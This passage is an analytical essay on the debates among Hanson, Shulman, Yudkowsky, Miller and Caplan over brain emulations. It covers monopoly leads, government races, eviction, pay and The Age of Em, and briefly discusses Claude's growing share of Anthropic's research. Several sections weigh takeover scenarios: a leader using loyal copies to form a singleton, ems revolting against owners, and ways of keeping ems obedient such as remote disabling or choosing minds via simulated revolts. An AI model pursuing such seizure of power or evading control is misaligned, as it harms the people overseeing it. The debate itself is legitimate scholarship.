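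The argument is correct, but only if rivals can rent the ems. Shulman's leader doesn't rent them out, so its rivals have only human researchers. It keeps the ems because it knows that its secrets may escape once it starts selling, and that a longer monopoly makes those secrets more valuable. Hanson's own story also weakens his reply, because if customers need months or years to accept ems, the leader gives up little rent by keeping them in the meantime. The leader also couldn't rent out a million engineers at $100,000 each, since the price would fall long before it reached the millionth. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies keep their source code private and sell services, so a leader could earn money and still keep its secret.

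James Miller partly supported Hanson, arguing that a rival with a worse design can borrow as much as it needs if investors expect it to make a profit eventually, so the leader has no *financial* advantage. Shulman replied that this assumes secure contracts and a government that doesn't seize the technology. Miller's example also assumes that the rival needs a lot of time as well as money. Hanson's point about opportunity cost therefore does little to answer Shulman, and his case for small leads has to depend on leaks.

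### Governments, races and war

Shulman doubted that a private race would last, because he thought any American or Chinese president who understood what was coming would nationalize the leading firm. Ems would otherwise put most voters out of work and upset the military balance. A government could then copy people loyal to it, disarm every other state and become a singleton, a single power controlling the world. Hanson doubted that copies would be so loyal. He also saw no reason why ems would lead to a more winner-take-all contest than other inventions that let firms undercut competitors on cost. He argued that governments had mostly left electronics alone, and that nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because they are useful only for war.

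In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller imagined a longer period of warning. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak computing for a thousand hours, enough to prove that it had made an em, perhaps one that took ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Such an em would be useless as a worker, but because everybody would know that computers were getting cheaper, they would see years ahead that ems were going to transform the economy. Governments might then spend trillions. The American and Chinese militaries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer that everyone go slowly and carefully, but each would do better by hurrying, whatever the other did. Early warning would give rivals time to catch up, as Hanson would expect, but also a reason to be less careful.

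Hanson complained that Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky all assumed people would think they were in a total war, and he answered them a week later in "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a contest and a contest as a fight to the death, and that such a war begins as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Governments had already wasted a lot of money on technology races they thought they had to win. He asked his critics to explain why ems were different from other big inventions, and to be careful not to start the war by talking about it.

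If scanning and brain models were ready long before computers were cheap enough, Hanson expected ems to replace workers gradually as computer prices fell. But he conceded that if computers were already cheap when one group made the last discovery in brain modeling, that group could suddenly gain enormous wealth, and might turn it into military power if it believed it was in a total war. He had guessed in June that the models might well come last, so by his own reckoning this more dangerous order was a real possibility.

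Yudkowsky replied that beliefs can create such a war only under some conditions. Where progress is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead even by keeping secrets. Where it is faster, secrecy lets one side win and sharing prevents it, so expectations decide the outcome. Where progress jumps abruptly, as he thought it would in AI, one more discovery lets somebody take over even after everyone has shared. He also denied that a singleton had to be violent, and found a future without one abhorrent because rival powers would waste resources on defense and on a race to seize the rest of the universe. He was willing to consider ems setting up a central system under majority control.

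Hanson, Shulman and Miller also disagreed about whether people would be safe among ems. Hanson had written in the *Spectrum* article that the short don't conspire to murder the tall, and that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans. He told Shulman that self-interest would restrain the powerful, as it always had. Shulman answered that the powerful spare weaker people partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and that this reason disappears when a person's work is worth less than his food. He added that most genocides of the last hundred years had targeted unusually prosperous minorities, which is roughly what human owners of capital would be. Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. Miller said yes, and argued that war had become rare mostly because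 it was no longer profitable.

Hanson was right that a large prize does not by itself make people fight. But he was forecasting a change within a few years as great as the one from farming to industry. The fact that governments left ordinary electronics alone is weak evidence that they would do the same with a change that large.

### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Today's AI companies offer a partial test of these views. Several sell models of similar strength, which fits Hanson's view that leads stay small, but they also have stronger unreleased models, so their products don show the full size of a lead. They use their own models for research, as Shulman expected of a leader in emulation. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*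 (2026), the company had Claude grade how automated a sample of about 15,000 tasks were, and found none that ran entirely without people. The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Claude's judgment has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal test at difficult points in real research, Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covers a possible later stage, described by Anthropic, in which AI fully improves itself and only computing power limits the pace, much as hardware does in Shulman's model. The comparison with ems is weaker in other ways. An em of a good engineer could do that engineer's whole job on its first day, while AI has taken over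 research a piece at a time, with rivals and governments watching. AI companies also already have paying customers, so the computers they use for research have the opportunity cost that Hanson described.

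## How emulations would live and die

At a subsistence wage, most ems would have little left after paying for the computer they run on. In Hanson's posts, an em rents its body or buys it on credit, whether that body is a robot or a share of a data center. It keeps the body as long as its work covers the payments.

Carl Shulman worked out what this means for training in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", his guest post of 23 November 2008 in Hanson and Yudkowsky. An em at subsistence can't spare thousands of hours for study, so an investor would lend one em the money for a course and copy the graduate, whose copies would repay the loan. Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run at human speed and the course takes a year. If a million copies of the graduate go to work, the course costs one cent per worker, and almost any gain in skill would be worth the price. Shulman expected trainers to run their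 students very fast. At a thousand times human speed, the course would take less than nine hours, so an expert could become obsolete overnight.

The four legal positions that Hanson listed in IEEE Spectrum differ in who pays for the hardware and what happens when the em's work stops covering the cost.

| Legal position | Who pays for the hardware | When the work no longer covers it |
|---|---|---|
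| Illegal worker | A black-market employer | The employer shuts the em down, out of reach of any court |
| Slave | The owner | The owner gives the hardware to a better worker |
| Free renter | The em, out of its wages | The landlord evicts it |
| Free debtor | The em, with a loan | The lender repossesses the body |

Hanson seems right that wages barely depend on which legal position prevails, since copying is equally profitable in all four cases. But the legal position could matter a great deal for how ems live, because a free em, unlike a slave, can leave a cruel employer or refuse to let anyone copy it.

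### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a single programmer template, Alice. When a new programming language replaces the one they all specialize in, investors train copies of another template, Bob. If each Alice earns just enough to pay $10,000 a year in rent for her hardware, a Bob who produces 5% more can offer $10,500. The Alices, who have no savings, would then lose their places on the hardware, whereas a human programmer who was 5% less productive than a colleague might get a smaller raise.

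The Alices would also foresee their fate. Shulman wondered whether they would accept it or use "politics, violence, and any means necessary" to get some capital. Most other ems would expect the same fate eventually, so the Alices could look for allies. Meanwhile, the investors who picked the templates, paid for the training and owned the hardware would receive the profits from the Alices' work.

Shulman thought that the power to rebel depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal title to wealth. Ems would be most of the population and might include the soldiers, so owners of capital, including the humans whom Hanson expected to live on their investments, would probably lose their property unless something kept the ems obedient. But if whole lineages were obedient enough to accept mass eviction, Shulman argued, somebody could also use them to set up a singleton, and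 the competitive world that Hanson described might not last.

Hanson answered the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He denied that eviction requires abnormally obedient people. In poor cultures, he wrote, people with ordinary personalities had accepted mass slavery, genocide, and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and most of those cultures were not totalitarian. He regarded our attitude to death as a luxury of the rich. Hunters had found farming repugnant too, but the groups that took it up did so well that they converted or displaced the others.

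He also thought that lenders might have to promise ems a retirement, "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality", before the ems would agree to a loan. He expected cultures that could do without such promises to have a substantial advantage. But if the cost of hardware is proportional to speed, an em that costs $10,000 a year at human speed costs $10 at a thousandth of it, so the advantage looks small, at least until retired ems greatly outnumber working ones.

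For cultures without the promise, Hanson listed six ways to avoid revolts. Most involved disabling bodies remotely, spreading evictions out over time and place, or choosing minds that had never rebelled, even in simulated revolts. One was to have other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

Hanson's answer weakens the link between the two halves of Shulman's dilemma, because a person could easily be capable of accepting eviction but not of conquering the world for somebody. An em only has to give up resisting to accept eviction, but conquest would require it to show initiative, keep secrets and stay loyal for what may be thousands of years of its own time.

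The historical evidence supports Hanson's argument less. Many victims of slavery and genocide never accepted their treatment and lost to stronger people. The ems facing eviction, by contrast, would belong to the majority and run the machines. Some of the precautions would also suit a conqueror, who could use simulated revolts to pick soldiers as an employer uses them to pick programmers.

Shulman replied that such methods could work, and that this was his point. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to create a singleton. Hanson gave no figure, but wrote that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither practice seemed remotely sufficient to produce a totalitarian world regime. He asked Shulman for the model behind the claim, and Shulman said he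 had one but would need several posts to explain it.

### Who counts in a bargain

When Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's business plan involved torture and murder, he was partly making a point about forecasting. People and governments often try to avoid what their era considers very wrong, such as killing millions of people, so a forecast that ignores morality may mispredict their behavior. He also doubted that ems would let humans treat them as goods "to be milked and traded around" for more than a week of human time.

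Hanson's reply about experiments on a willing volunteer covers only part of this. The volunteer agrees before the experiment, but a later copy goes insane, and an engineer might use thousands of copies. On revolt, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor killing the rich. Shulman pointed out that nobody would have to kill anyone. If the ems merely voted for the sort of redistribution common in modern societies, an equal share would be too little to keep a human alive.

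Shulman then cited Hanson's March 2008 post "Morality Is Overrated" against him. In it, Hanson had preferred deals between people, based on what they actually want, to moral demands for sacrifice. Shulman thought that if largely selfish humans made such a deal about ems, they would want to avoid Hanson's scenario. Hanson replied that possible people, if they could take part, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. He added that a free market in labor should be Pareto optimal, so no deal could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

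This depends on who "everyone" includes. If it includes every em the market would create, then any limit on copying makes somebody worse off by preventing their existence, and the market outcome passes the test almost automatically. Shulman answered that possible people can't take part in a deal today, and that by Hanson's own account deals favor people who already exist and have power. Hanson then argued instead that no ems exist yet, and that anyone now alive who can save some capital would gain enormously from unrestrained em growth. That is a better reason for a selfish human to agree, but it assumes the capital will be safe, which Shulman had doubted.

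### "Poor Folks Do Smile"

Hanson defended the ems' lives more directly in "Poor Folks Do Smile" in September 2009. He argued that few people in history had lived in such continuous torment that they would rather have been dead, and asked why a vast future of poor people horrified so many rich ones. He later made the same case for trillions of ems living near subsistence in "Lift Up Your Eyes", writing that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy, even if less than rich lives do.

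One reader thought Hanson should instead ask how many poor people would prefer never to have been born if they knew their brothers and sisters would then have lived better. Another attributed the disagreement to two ways of measuring welfare, by total and by average. If one future holds ten billion people whose lives rate 50 on some scale, and another holds a trillion whose lives rate 1, the second has twice the total welfare but a fiftieth of the average. Bryan Caplan wrote at Econlib (2009) that, as far as he understood, Hanson cares about the total and so would deny that he was predicting doom.

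Hanson wrote that it would of course be better if the poor were rich, but that he couldn't see why it would be better if they had never existed. In a later discussion, he told a critic that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans "sounds good to me". The critic wanted to improve lives rather than add more. Even if only total well-being matters, a poor and crowded economy may be a bad way to raise it. One reader suggested that machines built to be happy would add far more.

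In the angriest reply, a reader pointed out that children die of preventable diseases and hundreds of millions of people are malnourished. The reader thought Hanson was guessing at the psychology of the rich while ignoring the obvious reason for their horror. *Lift Up Your Eyes* doesn't really deal with this. It cites a film about Haitians who keep their good spirits after a disaster, and a survey that ranked Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico as the happiest places in the world. But the survey leaves out children who have died, and most people in Mexico and Puerto Rico live far above subsistence.

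But ems would have no infant mortality and need never go hungry, so we can't infer much about their lives from the worst parts of human poverty. In *What is "subsistence"?* (2009), a blogger agreed that our descendants would spend everything on survival, but thought that survival might come to require a great deal. They might need advanced mathematics to foresee cosmic disasters, or huge displays of energy to scare off predators, so their bare necessities could look luxurious to us.

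### Work and retirement in *The Age of Em*

In his 2016 book, Hanson still predicts subsistence wages. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson explains that the ablest workers could be as plentiful as any others, so they would no longer earn much extra for being smart or healthy. If employers today hire janitors partly because lawyers cost more, employers of ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Hanson adds that wages will be low only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and ems don't organize to avoid competing with each other.

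The largest addition is a working life built around very short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. Citing research on fatigue, he estimates that a person loses about 0.1% of mental performance per minute of work and recovers 1% per minute of rest, so about a tenth of the workday should go to breaks, with an hour or two between them. He concludes that many jobs would be divided into tasks of about an hour, and that many spurs would last about that long.

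In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how copying emulations (ems) could combine constant work with frequent vacations. One em takes every day off. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure, though at any moment 99.9% of the ems are working. A hospital could likewise save a surgeon em after a good night's sleep and start each shift from that saved state. These methods suit only tasks that need no memory of the day before. When a commenter on Econlib proposed running an em chef for one recipe and then switching it off, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

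Ending a spur is milder than the evictions in Hanson's 2008 posts, because many nearly identical copies carry on. Hanson expects ems to be unusually relaxed about it. As Alexander puts it, falling asleep and not waking would feel like handing over to another version of oneself. Even if only some people can think of it that way, they are the ones who would volunteer, and their copies would fill the economy.

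The book groups the copies of one person into "copy clans", which might share finances and legal liability and have their own political representatives. Alexander imagines a council for all the Elon Musks, and dating advice based on how earlier Musks got on with earlier Taylor Swifts. A clan could look after members who lose their jobs. It would also give the Alices the shared money and political voice they would need to resist eviction.

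The idea of retiring at slow speed also comes up again. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. It slows to a thousandth of human speed, which costs 10 cents a year, and lives indefinitely on the 1% interest from its savings. Alternatively, thousands of copies pool their savings, and all but one randomly chosen survivor disappear. The slow em experiences one week every twenty years or so, and Alexander jokes that somebody would probably blow up the data center before the em had experienced more than a few minutes.

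In his reply to Caplan's review, Hanson says the whole age of em would last only a year or two of human time, and that he can say little about what comes afterwards. An em that retired at a thousandth of human speed would experience those two years as about 18 hours, so almost all of its promised retirement would fall in an era about which Hanson makes no forecast.

### Pain, docility and Caplan's review

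Caplan had once been cheerful about this future. After a conversation with Hanson, he summed it up at Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Humans would grow richer, as the economist Julian Simon had expected, because they owned land, capital and robots. Only the machines would live at subsistence. Several of his readers were shocked that he cared so little about copies of human minds. Another pointed out that most people own very little capital.

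In his June 2016 review, also on Econlib, Caplan argued that Hanson made the ems' lives sound too pleasant. In the book, Hanson predicted that they would have good entertainment and be free from hunger, pain and sudden death. Caplan asked why their creators wouldn't use these three dangers as threats. Hanson had noted that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers used it, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard for fear of execution and built the bomb quickly.

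The argument continued in a second post on Econlib. Hanson said that most people in history had not been slaves, and that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity. Caplan answered that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to produce. He thought that slave owners had needed rewards as well as terror because they couldn't tell what each slave could do, so harsh quotas led to wasteful punishments. An owner of many nearly identical ems would have a much better idea of what each could do. One example from the Soviet Union can't settle which method gets the best work out of people, but Caplan is right that we can learn little about workers who aren't free to leave from research on those who are. Much of what ems' lives are like would therefore depend on whether they are free.

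Caplan's other objection is about who would be copied. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as humans do, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. He thought that if they did, most of the book's detail about em society would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

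In his reply about pain, Hanson wrote that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and that jobs calling for creativity, initiative or the power to inspire others need motives other than fear. Employers could still find people this capable who are also docile, because they would have billions to choose from. If one person in a million has enough talent for some job, that is about 8,000 people, and if one in a hundred of those is exceptionally obedient, employers would have 80 candidates and need only one. They would also weigh the risk of revolt, so a slightly less brilliant worker who never rebels could be the better choice.

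Docile ems would make Shulman's evictions easy and would also protect human owners, which is why Caplan wanted them. He calculated that if ems live through millennia in one human year, and each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance of a seizure in that year is about 40%. This assumes roughly a hundred generations, each with an independent chance. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan himself expected employers to select ems so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat.

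But this is the obedience that Shulman feared, and Caplan doesn't say what would happen if a government or a single firm owned the docile copies. When a commenter suggested that a small group of humans would control the ems and keep the rewards, Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, citing how little control stockholders have over public companies. His answer describes ordinary employees fairly, but it applies less well to workers chosen for obedience out of the whole human race.

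Alexander liked the book, but in *Book Review* he doubts that anyone can foresee a society in such detail. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% in any case. As evidence that long-range forecasts can succeed, he cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Alexander checked its 28 predictions and found only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected, for instance, that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that stronger competition will push people toward the best institutions. Low wages require only a few people willing to accept them, but copy clans and pooled pensions require whole societies to discover and adopt good arrangements. Hanson estimates that they would have a year or two of human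 time to do so.
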